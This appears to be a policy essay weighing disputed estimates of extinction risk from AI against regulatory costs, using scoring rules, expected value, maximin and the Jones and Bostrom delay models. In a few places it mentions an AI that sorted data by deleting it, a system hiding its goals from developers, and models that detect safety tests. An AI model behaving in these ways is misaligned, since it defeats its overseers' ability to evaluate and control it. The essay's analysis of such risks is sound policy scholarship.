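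Some people inside the field now give much higher figures for extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance above 10% within a decade, and that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who gave no number but spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. These people know the strongest models well, so legislators have reason to listen to what they have seen, but less reason to rely on their numbers. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the risk at 10% to 20%, but told CNN that anybody who gives such a figure is "just making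 a wild guess".

### Whether a good record would help

A forecaster who can't explain a number might still earn trust through a record of accurate forecasts. Forecasters measure accuracy with scoring rules. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. An 80% forecast of rain scores −0.22 if it rains and −1.61 if it stays dry, and a perfect score is 0. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. The same forecast scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry, and lower is better.

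The logarithmic and Brier scores only slightly penalize a forecaster who exaggerates rare dangers. Suppose a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of happening and a forecaster says 1%. Almost certainly it doesn't happen, and the forecaster loses 0.01 on the logarithmic score and 0.0001 on the Brier score, far less than the effect of luck on a single question about rain.

Narayanan and Kapoor work out how long such a habit could go unnoticed. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. In each set the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them exactly. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so when the truth is 0.2%, G says 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor then calculate how many forecasts each must make before there is a 95% chance that F has the better score.

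G's floor, ε, is 0.01. Only a fraction ε of the questions have true probabilities below the floor, and G errs only on those. On such a question, F's expected advantage is on the order of ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all questions, the advantage is about ε² (one in ten thousand) under the logarithmic score and ε³ (one in a million) under the Brier score. Luck makes single scores vary much more than this, with a variance of around 0.1, and averaging N scores reduces its effect only in proportion to the square root of N. Reducing the effect of luck below F's advantage therefore takes about 1/ε⁴ forecasts (a hundred million) under the logarithmic score and about 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) under the Brier score.

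These numbers depend on F and G answering different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck in their scores would cancel out when someone compared them. Roughly a hundred thousand questions would then be enough under either rule, or about a thousand if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate the problem when they call the exaggeration "empirically undetectable", but they are mostly right in practice, because it would be very hard to collect a thousand settled questions about rare catastrophes, and someone who forecasts floods and coups well might not forecast superintelligence well.

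Some suspect that forecasters overestimate the risk of extinction more often than they underestimate it. A forecaster who assigns an event zero probability gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score if it happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to pick the high end of a range. People who believe that AI will transform the world are also more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it.

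By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. Both groups also underestimated AI's scores on three other tests. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that if anyone's estimates deserved weight, it was the superforecasters', and these results weaken the case for that preference on AI. They don't show that the experts are right about extinction, however. Across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their views on long-term risks.

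### Estimating the risk in parts

The law professor Matthew Tokson replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that extinction by AI is unprecedented only if people treat it as a single event. Most scenarios have three components: somebody builds a superintelligence, it turns out to be misaligned, and it destroys or displaces humanity.

He finds precedents for each of the three components. Machines already beat people at chess, Go and many standardised tests. Existing systems have gone wrong in ways nobody intended, such as one that learned to sort data quickly by deleting all of it. Companies and human agents also often fail to serve the people they are supposed to work for. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have gone extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate. A forecaster can use these precedents to estimate a probability for each component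 and then multiply the three.

Tokson gives no figures for the three components. His precedents show that each is possible, but they hardly narrow down its probability, and a reasonable person could choose anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Multiplying three values of 0.1 gives an extinction risk of 0.001, while three values of 0.9 give 0.73, about 700 times as much. Among the AI experts in the tournament, the upper quartile was only 48 times the lower, so on these numbers the method allows more disagreement than their unexplained guesses did.

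Better evidence about one component still leaves a wide range of estimates. If the first component has a probability of 0.8, the panel's 2026 figure for AGI, and the other two each lie between 0.1 and 0.9, the product ranges from 0.008 to 0.65. The 0.8 is generous, since superintelligence is less likely than AGI. The other two probabilities could also be lower than 0.1. With the first at 0.8, each would have to be about 0.07 to produce the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%.

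The estimate also depends on how many parts a forecaster chooses. Multiplying three parts with even chances gives 12.5%. If a sceptic splits the last part into an attack, a failure of defences and a failure to recover, there are five parts, and even chances for each give about 3%. The multiplication is correct only if the forecaster estimates each probability assuming that the earlier parts have happened. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 50% chance at each of six stages of the contest for the Republican nomination, and so about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination. According to *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, Silver probably overlooked how strongly success at one stage was correlated with success at the next. The parts of an AI disaster could be correlated too, since a system able to hide its goals from its developers would probably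 also be good at defeating them.

Tokson also relies on expert opinion, writing that a majority of AI experts give a probability of at least 10% to extinction or its equivalent. If he means the 2023 survey, he overstates the result. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) puts the share between 37.8% and 51.4%, so he can claim at most a bare majority. On the question with a 5% median, most researchers must have answered below 10%.

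His precedents show that history offers some guidance. They give a legislature reason to take the danger seriously, but not to cite the 10% estimate in a bill's preamble.

### What a legislature can do with a wide range

Some forecasters defend numbers on the more modest ground that they are clearer than words. A legislator who hears that a risk is "negligible" can't tell whether the speaker means one in a hundred or one in a million. Numbers also let people follow how opinion changes. In mid-December 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. By 11 February 2022, two days after a news outlet had flatly predicted that there would be no invasion, the figure was 70%. Russia invaded on 24 February. But Russia had attacked Ukraine before and its troops were visibly gathering, whereas people disagree about whether a hostile superintelligence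 would give any warning.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs, because forecasters can build a track record on them. They are less consistent about extinction, arguing that nobody can estimate the risk and then asserting that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase it. One reader commented on the essay that if forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions would backfire or that the danger is small. The objection is fair, since a claim about how restrictions would affect the risk needs a reference class or a theory as much as any other claim does. Narayanan and Kapoor promise an argument for theirs in a later essay. They also maintain that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of evidence, but that rule doesn't help estimate the risk.

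Another reader pointed out that a legislature could have a perfect forecast and still not know how much a law would lower the risk. Scientists can calculate what an asteroid will do if nobody intervenes and compare that with a plan to deflect it. There is no such baseline for AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. Most published estimates also don't specify what governments are assumed to have done. One exception is in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, where Marcus Williams of OpenAI gives a 70% chance of extinction within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. That figure would be more useful to a legislator alongside his estimate with regulation.

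A legislature can't just take the midpoint of estimates that run from 0.001 to 0.73, because the result depends on the type of average. The ordinary average of the two ends is 37%, while the geometric mean, which suits numbers that differ by large factors, is 2.7%. The legislature can instead look for laws that would be worth having even at the low end. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million deaths on average, so a law that removed a hundredth of the danger would save 80,000 lives. A duty to report dangerous incidents would be well worth having if it did that much. A long ban on more capable models might not be, because it could delay medicines. But a sceptic can reject even the low end as too high. At the graduates' estimate of 1 in 30 million, the same law would save about three lives. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want policies that do some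 good even if the risk is negligible.

### Whether other law rests on estimates this weak

Tokson thinks the principle about reasonable disagreement would invalidate many existing laws if governments took it seriously. He points out that policymakers have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate or guess at the risks. He wants them to do the same for AI, using maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He supported SB 1047 as a small step.

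He concedes that AI is more uncertain than any of his examples, and the difference is large. Climate scientists have a physical theory and a long temperature record. Epidemiologists have earlier pandemics to study. Genetically modified crops come closest to AI, because some governments restricted them without evidence that they had hurt anyone. But regulators could at least grow and test each crop.

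Still, these laws didn't need an agreed probability for the worst case. Their supporters had to show that a danger was credible and that the measure's benefits outweighed its burdens. A legislature could defend an AI law in the same way, which would also partly satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor. Reasonable people can reject the belief that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. They would find it much harder to deny that the possibility can't be ruled out, when researchers at the leading laboratories say they fear it and experiments have found weak evidence of the behaviour that could cause it. The belief that nobody can rule out extinction can support a duty to test models or report incidents. To justify halting a whole line of research, a government would need to know much more about the size of the risk, or have a reason to act without knowing it.

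## Choosing a policy when the probabilities are disputed

Expected value is the standard way to compare an uncertain benefit with a cost. It is the sum of a choice's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a catastrophe has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, and a law would remove a fraction *r* of the risk at a cost *C*. The law would prevent an expected loss of *p* × *r* × *L*, so it is worth having when that product exceeds *C*.

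A law that costs 5 units and removes a fifth of the danger of a 1,000-unit catastrophe is worth passing if the probability of the catastrophe is above 2.5% (5 divided by 200). At 3%, the AI experts' median estimate for extinction by AI before 2100, the law prevents an expected loss of 6 units, which is more than it costs. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, it prevents an expected loss of only 0.76 units, so two legislators who agreed about everything except which forecast to use would have to vote in opposite ways.

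The fraction *r* matters as much as the probability, and people know even less about it. If the probability is 3%, the law costs more than it saves unless it removes at least a sixth of the danger. If the probability is 0.38%, no law that costs 5 units is worth adopting, because removing the whole danger would save only 3.8 units. A legislator who trusted the lower figure would have to look for a much cheaper law.

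### Putting a value on the loss

Governments already put a monetary value on lives when they write safety rules, and the economist Jones (2025) applies this approach to extinction in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* Jones uses the figure of about $10 million per life that is common in US agencies. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than US output per person in a year. Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of a year's output in response.

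In Jones's main case, extinction has a 1% chance of happening at the end of the next decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's national output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year on reducing the risk, even if the calculation gives no weight to future generations. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best share of output to spend averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

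The forecasters' disagreement also affects whether any spending is worthwhile. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, his approximate formula justifies spending only if the risk exceeds about a third of a percent per decade. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the experts' 3% comes to a little under 0.4% per decade, which would justify some spending. The superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 0.05% per decade, which is too low to justify any. Even in the main case, the best amount would be zero if spending were only a fifth as effective as Jones assumes, and nobody has measured how effective it is.

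Counting people who have not been born yet would make the loss far larger. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, often use this argument for preventing catastrophes. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that a democratic government can't base its policy on this reasoning, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on catastrophic risks than governments do.

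### Deciding without a probability

Some economists distinguish risk, where people can assign probabilities to outcomes, from uncertainty, where they can list the outcomes but not say how likely each is. The second is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who drew the distinction in 1921. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers it a real problem for regulators and gives AI as a possible case. He doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

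A regulator can sometimes use breakeven analysis to decide without probabilities. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the rule is worth having even at the low end. The method fails when the benefits could be less than the cost, as with the law in the example above. Sunstein also rejects the old suggestion that people who know nothing should treat every probability as equally likely. For extinction by AI, that would mean acting on an average probability of 50%, a figure based only on ignorance.

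Leaving the catastrophe out of the calculation is no better. In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Farber (2022) warns that doing so could seriously skew the analysis. He includes runaway AI among the dangers whose likelihood is hard to quantify because they have no precedent.

### Maximin and its conditions

Maximin needs no probabilities because it compares only the worst outcome of each option. Tokson thinks it suits AI because the technology's future is uncertain and catastrophe is a substantial possibility. He concludes that regulation is better than waiting for the costs and benefits to become easier to measure.

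The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose defence of the rule Sunstein examines, illustrates it with a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets the player shot, and the other pays $50 or earns a slap on the wrist. A player who has no idea of the odds would be foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50. But if the player knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million, the first gamble might be better. Gardiner takes three conditions for using maximin from the philosopher John Rawls and adds a fourth:

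1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. People care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that people can hardly accept.
4. The threat is realistic.

Extinction clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes. Whether the threat is realistic depends on how much evidence a legislature demands, but the concerns of researchers at the leading laboratories make it hard to dismiss as fantasy. The condition about probabilities is a problem for Tokson because he argues that forecasters can estimate the risk from precedents, and he relies on a figure of 10%. If those estimates are good enough to use, a legislature should use them to calculate expected value. If they are not, they can't support his claim that the risk is substantial. He could reply that they are good enough to show that the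 threat is realistic but too rough for an expected-value calculation.

The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Gardiner thought that climate change met it because the world economy could manage the cost of cutting emissions. Sunstein disagrees, because following maximin would require heavy immediate spending and would probably increase poverty and unemployment. He says that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. The condition could hold for a duty to report dangerous incidents, which costs little, but not for a long halt to AI development. Maximin is therefore easiest to defend for inexpensive laws, which are easy to justify without it.

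Economists have also objected that only an infinitely cautious person would follow maximin. Sunstein answers that the objection assumes the person knows the probabilities, which nobody does under Knightian uncertainty. He concedes that the objection has force when people know that the probability lies within a low range. If everyone agreed that the chance of disaster was between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin could still require eliminating it at almost any cost. He also thinks that complete uncertainty is rare and that regulators can usually place a probability within some range.

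Sunstein himself proposes asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Suppose that allowing a technology could bring either $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin implies a ban, but a country can easily absorb a loss of $10 million, so the ban would be a mistake. For AI, the worst case is worse than almost anything else, but the possible gains are also immense, so Sunstein's questions, though useful in easier cases, do not settle this one.

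### Why strict maximin gives no reason to regulate

Tokson says that a law is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe. That aim is sensible, but it isn't maximin. Reducing a risk means changing a probability, and maximin ignores probabilities.

Suppose a legislature requires safety tests that make extinction less likely but can't rule it out. Extinction is the worst outcome with or without the law, so strict maximin gives no reason to pass it. If the legislature breaks the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes, the law looks worse, because survivors would have paid for the tests and received some medicines later. Even a worldwide ban that nobody could evade might be no better under maximin, since a pandemic or a nuclear war could still kill everyone.

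One repair is to ignore unrealistic outcomes. If a law made extinction by AI so unlikely that it no longer counted as realistic, the worst remaining case would be better with the law than without it. But the result then depends on the threshold for "realistic". If the threshold is 1%, a law that lowers the risk from 3% to 1.5% leaves extinction as the worst case, so it gets no credit, while a law that lowers the risk from 1.01% to 0.99% gets full credit for removing extinction from consideration.

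*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes two better foundations in decision theory. One is ambiguity aversion, which means that people who can't settle on a probability should decide as if the least favourable credible one were true. In the opening example, suppose that 0.38% and 3% are the lowest and highest credible estimates. At 3%, the expected loss is 30 without the law and 29 with it (24 plus the law's cost of 5). The law is therefore slightly better, and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% has no effect on the decision.

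This repair gives great power to whoever supplies the highest credible estimate. Some people at the laboratories put the risk at 50%, and a legislature would have to decide whether to count their estimates. Pessimism can also work against the law. If the law might remove only a tenth of the danger instead of a fifth, a consistent pessimist has to assume a tenth. The expected loss with the law is then 27 plus 5, or 32, which is worse than the 30 expected from doing nothing.

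The other foundation is risk avoidance, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes even when people know the probabilities. If a legislature counted the expected loss from extinction seven times over, the law would pass even at a probability of 0.38%, because seven times 0.76 is 5.3. Many people think a disaster with no survivors deserves more weight than its expected loss alone would give it. But the legislature would have to choose the multiplier, and a multiplier of six would reverse the result.

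Both repairs let a legislature credit a law for lowering a risk that it can't remove. Bengio likewise argues that merely reducing the probability of a catastrophe would be a win. But both repairs reintroduce probabilities, so a legislature can't use maximin to avoid the forecasters' dispute.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Expected value also has difficulty with extreme cases. In Yudkowsky's "Pascal's mugging," a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill an enormous number of people by magic if he doesn't get it. Nobody believes him, but if there is any chance that he is telling the truth, he can name a number of victims so large that the expected loss exceeds five dollars. Someone who always followed expected value would have to pay him and anyone else who told the same story.

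The same thing happens to the law in the opening example if the loss is large enough. If counting future generations multiplies the loss by a million, the threshold falls from 2.5% to 1 in 40 million. Even the college graduates' estimate of 1 in 30 million would then justify the law, as would almost any other fear about AI that anyone could describe.

Opponents of the law can use the same argument. The law itself has some tiny chance of leading to extinction, perhaps by delaying an AI system that could have stopped an engineered plague. Multiplied by the same vast loss, that chance could outweigh everything else. The legislature would have to compare two tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate.

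The economist Martin Weitzman reached a related result about climate change in 2009, known as the dismal theorem. It concerns probability distributions with "fat tails", in which extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse. If each tenfold increase in a loss only halves its probability, each step adds five times as much to the expected loss as the one before, so the total has no limit. Weitzman showed that with a fat tail, and a common assumption about how badly people suffer as their consumption approaches zero, the expected benefit of protecting a little consumption in the worst futures is infinite. Putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation makes the benefit finite, but the answer then depends heavily on that value.

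If only living people count, the loss from extinction is limited to the eight billion alive now, so the theorem doesn't show that governments should make unlimited sacrifices to prevent it. Sunstein's earlier article *Maximin* (2020) lists fat tails among the situations where avoiding the worst case may make sense, but warns that the hard cases are those where doing so also imposes very high costs or eliminates very large gains.

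Defenders of the precautionary principle often require a minimum level of plausibility, which is one way to limit such arguments. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster lists several versions, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement" and J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson's "de minimis requirement", named after the legal maxim that the law doesn't concern itself with trifles. A cut-off of one in a million would exclude the mugger and the graduates' estimate, but not the superforecasters' 0.38%, which is 3,800 times the cut-off.

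But cut-offs are easy to manipulate. Someone could divide a 0.38% risk into 4,000 scenarios, each with a probability below one in a million, and then ignore them all. To prevent this, a legislature would have to add up the probabilities of all the ways AI could cause extinction before applying the cut-off.

Bengio rejects the comparison between concern about AI and Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite punishment is reason enough to believe in God. He notes that the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%, which is far from tiny. His case also doesn't need infinite losses, because AI could do unacceptable harm well short of extinction. Even at 0.38%, he would be right that this is an ordinary decision about risk. But a legislature also has to consider how much its own law changes the risk. If a single state's reporting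 rule lowered the risk by one in a billion, an argument for the rule that relied on trillions of future people would again face the mugging objection.

### What restraint costs

Besides creating paperwork, a law that delays useful AI deprives people of income and medicines. Jones and Bostrom have made the most developed attempts to weigh these losses against the risk of extinction, and both attempts depend heavily on a few assumptions.

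Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. He values a year of life for the average American at about 6 times a year's consumption. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the yearly risk times this multiple is less than the growth rate. At a 1% risk the product is 6%, so people should use the AI, but at a 2% risk it is 12%, so they should never start.

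As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them relative to extra consumption. At a 1% risk, they should stop when this ratio reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on gamma, the number economists use to describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When gamma is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. They should then run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When gamma is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling however much people consume, so they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk.

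Jones says that his yearly risks are "completely made up", and his second model doesn't use them. Instead, AI poses a one-time risk of extinction when people first use it, and he calculates the highest risk worth taking. He compares an AI that only raises growth from 2% to 10% with one that also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Gamma | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth only | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth and half the death rate |
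|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Higher consumption alone justifies little risk once gamma is 2 or more. Even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk to only 7.1% at a gamma of 2 and 2.6% at a gamma of 3. Longer lives justify much more risk, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. So the case against restraint depends much more on medicine than on growth. Without the medical gains, a 3% risk would be acceptable at a gamma of 2 but not at 3.

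Putting the forecasters' figures straight into the table would be a mistake, because their estimates include the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence before 2100, whereas Jones needs the risk if people go ahead. That risk must be at least as high, and could be much higher if a forecaster thinks superintelligence is unlikely.

Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would disagree, and he accepts that their view could lead to lower limits. He leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer, which is the aim of most proposed laws. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses and, after correcting an error in his code, reported cases in which the best choice included one.

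Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, now stresses the harm of delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, raising life expectancy to about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, launching it gives people more expected years of life than never building it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 40.

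That figure depends mostly on the assumed 1,400 years. If a superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. If it added one year, the limit would be 2.4%, and a 3% risk would be too high. Nobody has shown that a superintelligence could stop ageing, so the benefit is at least as speculative as the danger. *Maximin* calls such possible gains "miracles" and suggests that they may be a mirror image of worst cases. Anyone who uses an unproven catastrophe to justify a law should also consider the unproven benefits, such as a cure for ageing, that count against it.

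Few laws would prevent superintelligence permanently, so Bostrom's calculations about delay are more useful to a legislature. Waiting allows safety research to reduce the danger, but people continue to die in the meantime. In his simplest model, if safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a starting risk of 5% is too low to justify any delay. A starting risk of 20% justifies about eight months, and 50% justifies over nine years. The justified delays are longer if people give less weight to years in the distant future. With a discount rate of 3% a year, a starting risk of 20% justifies 2.6 years and 50% justifies 11.3 years.

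His assumptions also imply a test for a particular law. A one-year delay is about as bad as a 2.4-percentage-point risk of extinction, because roughly that share of people would die waiting. If the starting risk is 3%, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk to about 0.6%, which is a lot to expect from one year of research. A one-month safety test needs to lower the risk by only about 0.2 percentage points, and a duty to report incidents may cause no delay.

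Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a system capable of AGI to study, so he favours moving quickly to that point and then, in many of his scenarios, pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He also lists ways a badly designed pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful organisations or secret military programmes, rules might produce box-ticking instead of safety work, or a temporary halt might become permanent.

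The calculation should also include other dangers. Bostrom suggests that a well-behaved superintelligence could help to prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. In the opening example, suppose that by delaying superintelligence, the law exposes people to an extra 0.1% risk of another catastrophe as bad as the one from AI. That adds 1 unit to the law's expected harm and raises the threshold from 2.5% to 3%, so on the experts' estimate the law would only break even. Delay could also reduce other dangers, since AI nearly as capable as a superintelligence might make weapons easier to build before anything more capable could defend against them.

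Bostrom's results concern only the interests of people alive now, and he says that they don't by themselves support any policy. In a note to the online version, he warns readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. Some readers objected that society shouldn't base decisions only on the interests of people alive now. One reply was that voters and governments usually decide on an even narrower basis, giving little weight to people who might live in future millennia and not much even to living people in other countries.

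Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on the benefits AI brings. In Jones's model, if AI brings wealth but no medical benefits, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as people discount the future less. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because future generations would live longer too.

The surgery analogy also leaves out consent. A patient decides whether to have an operation, but a few companies could launch a superintelligence on everyone's behalf. Bostrom acknowledges that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch than young and comfortable people do, and he thinks that giving priority to the worst off generally favours launching sooner. That may be a reason for a legislature to choose an earlier date, but not for leaving the decision to a company.

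### The case for caution

Bengio agrees that AI could bring immense benefits, but he thinks a medical breakthrough that doubled life expectancy would not be worth much if it came with a risk that everyone would die or lose their freedom. He would rather slow down and cure cancer a little later, using the time to learn how to control the systems. He also notes that many people who argue for speed are very rich or have a financial interest in it, while everybody shares the danger.

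In Jones's table, people with a gamma (risk aversion) of 2 should accept a risk of up to 29% in exchange for a doubling of life expectancy. Bengio gives no limit of his own, and his argument is stronger as a claim about timing. If slowing down only postpones the cure, the choice is between a few years of its benefits and a lower chance of losing everything. Bostrom replies that some people will die in those years, and whether that is worth it depends on how much the delay reduces the risk.

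Bengio wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. He points out that nobody can yet show how to make a superintelligence behave as its developers intend. This is a good reason to reject complacency and to fund safety research even if the probability is uncertain. He also makes the stronger claim that rational decision-making under such uncertainty leads to the precautionary principle. But expected value supports the principle only if the danger is large enough compared with what people give up, and maximin supports it only under Gardiner's conditions.

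Another approach is to assume that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then look for ways this could be prevented. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne do this in an article, and call the possibilities "survival stories". Technical limits might stop AI from becoming powerful enough, people might ban it, powerful systems might turn out to have harmless goals, or people might reliably control systems with harmful goals. Vredenburgh, commenting on the article, thinks this approach usefully shifts the burden of proof to people who are confident of survival, because they have to say which story they expect and what institutions it would need.

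A legislature can also use the stories to think about *r*, the fraction of the danger that a law would remove. Suppose that each of the four has an even chance of saving humanity if the others fail. The chance that all four fail is then one in sixteen, or 6.25%. If a law raised the chance of reliable control from 50% to 60%, the danger would fall to 5%. That is a reduction of a fifth, as in the opening example, and the law would easily pass. The even chances are invented, but a legislator can at least ask which of the four stories a bill would make more likely.

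Vredenburgh doubts that the stories are as separate as this calculation requires. She uses the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between a decisive risk, in which an agent with central control causes a sudden disaster, and a risk that builds up gradually as AI weakens many connected institutions. She compares the gradual kind to a financial crisis, in which banks grow fragile over years without anyone correcting it, until a shock makes them fail together. Ordinary AI could cause this kind of disaster, so it would remain a danger even if technical limits prevented superintelligence or a law guarded against a single hostile machine. She suggests monitoring how well whole systems withstand shocks, much as central banks run stress tests.

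Vredenburgh also doubts that politicians will ban dangerous AI after careful reflection. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think an accident that turns the public against AI is a more promising route to a ban. But a regulator who deliberately kept safety rules weak in the hope of an accident would be using the victims as a means to help others, which many people consider wrong. A regulator who didn't intend an accident would have to rely on one happening by chance that was bad enough to change the law but not bad enough to end humanity. Vredenburgh concludes that if regulators refuse to use people in this way, humanity's survival will depend largely on luck.

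## Acting early or waiting for evidence

Most people who want to delay AI laws hope for better information, such as experiments or near misses that show which dangers are real and which rules would reduce them. AI systems gain abilities quickly, but researchers need time to find out what harm those abilities do. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

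The dilemma is worst for dangers that depend on abilities AI doesn't have yet. Police can count the victims of AI scams, but researchers who study loss of control have to rely on theory and laboratory experiments. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of that time were not capable enough to cause a loss of control. But waiting doesn't guarantee better evidence. They also found that safety tests had become less reliable, because more models could tell a test from real use.

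### Why irreversibility matters

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described a similar problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, summarises it in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), people often can't anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. When cars were new, a city could easily have kept its centre free of traffic, but nobody knew how many cars there would be. By the time people knew, their homes, shops and jobs depended on driving.

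A city can still restrict cars if it is willing to pay for the change. After a permanent loss of control over a superintelligence, people could no longer negotiate any change, so acting late could do far more harm than it usually does.

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out how irreversibility should affect a decision when more information is coming. Suppose a government is considering a dam in a wild valley. It can't restore the valley once it builds, but if it waits a year, it can still build and will know more about how much electricity people need. Waiting therefore has an extra value, called option value, even for a government that doesn't mind taking risks. Comparing today's average estimates leaves this value out. But the extra value exists only if the government could learn something that would change its decision.

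Both sides of the AI dispute can argue that waiting keeps options open. Launching a superintelligence may be irreversible, which is a reason to delay the launch. A law can also be hard to reverse, because the agency that enforces it and the companies it protects from competitors have reasons to defend it. The two cases are not equal, since legislatures sometimes repeal laws and extinction would be permanent. But a bad law could make a catastrophe more likely, for instance by making laboratories spend their safety budgets on the wrong danger.

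### When waiting is worth it

In the earlier example, the catastrophe has a probability of 3% and would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and the law costs 5 units and removes a fifth of the danger. The expected loss, including the cost of the law, is 29 units if the legislature passes the law now and 30 if it never does.

It could also wait for a warning. Suppose a late law removes the same fifth of the danger but costs 10, because companies have to change finished systems in a hurry. Let *q* be the chance that, if the catastrophe is coming, a warning arrives in time for the legislature to act. There are three cases:

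- The catastrophe isn't coming (97%). No warning arrives and the legislature spends nothing.
- The catastrophe is coming and a warning arrives in time. The expected loss is 810, which is 800 plus the law's cost of 10.
- The catastrophe is coming and no warning arrives in time. The loss is 1,000.

The expected loss from waiting is 0.03 × [810*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*)], which simplifies to 30 − 5.7*q*. Waiting is better than acting now when that loss is below 29, so *q* has to exceed about 18%.

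That threshold is low because, although a late law costs twice as much as an early one, the legislature pays for it only in the few cases where it needs one. It pays for an early law in every case. Other assumptions change the threshold considerably.

| Change to the example | Waiting is better if *q* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| The catastrophe has a probability of 10% | 79% |
| The catastrophe has a probability of 0.38% | 0% (always better) |
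| The late law removes only a tenth of the danger | 37% |
| A false alarm occurs in a tenth of the cases without danger | 35% |

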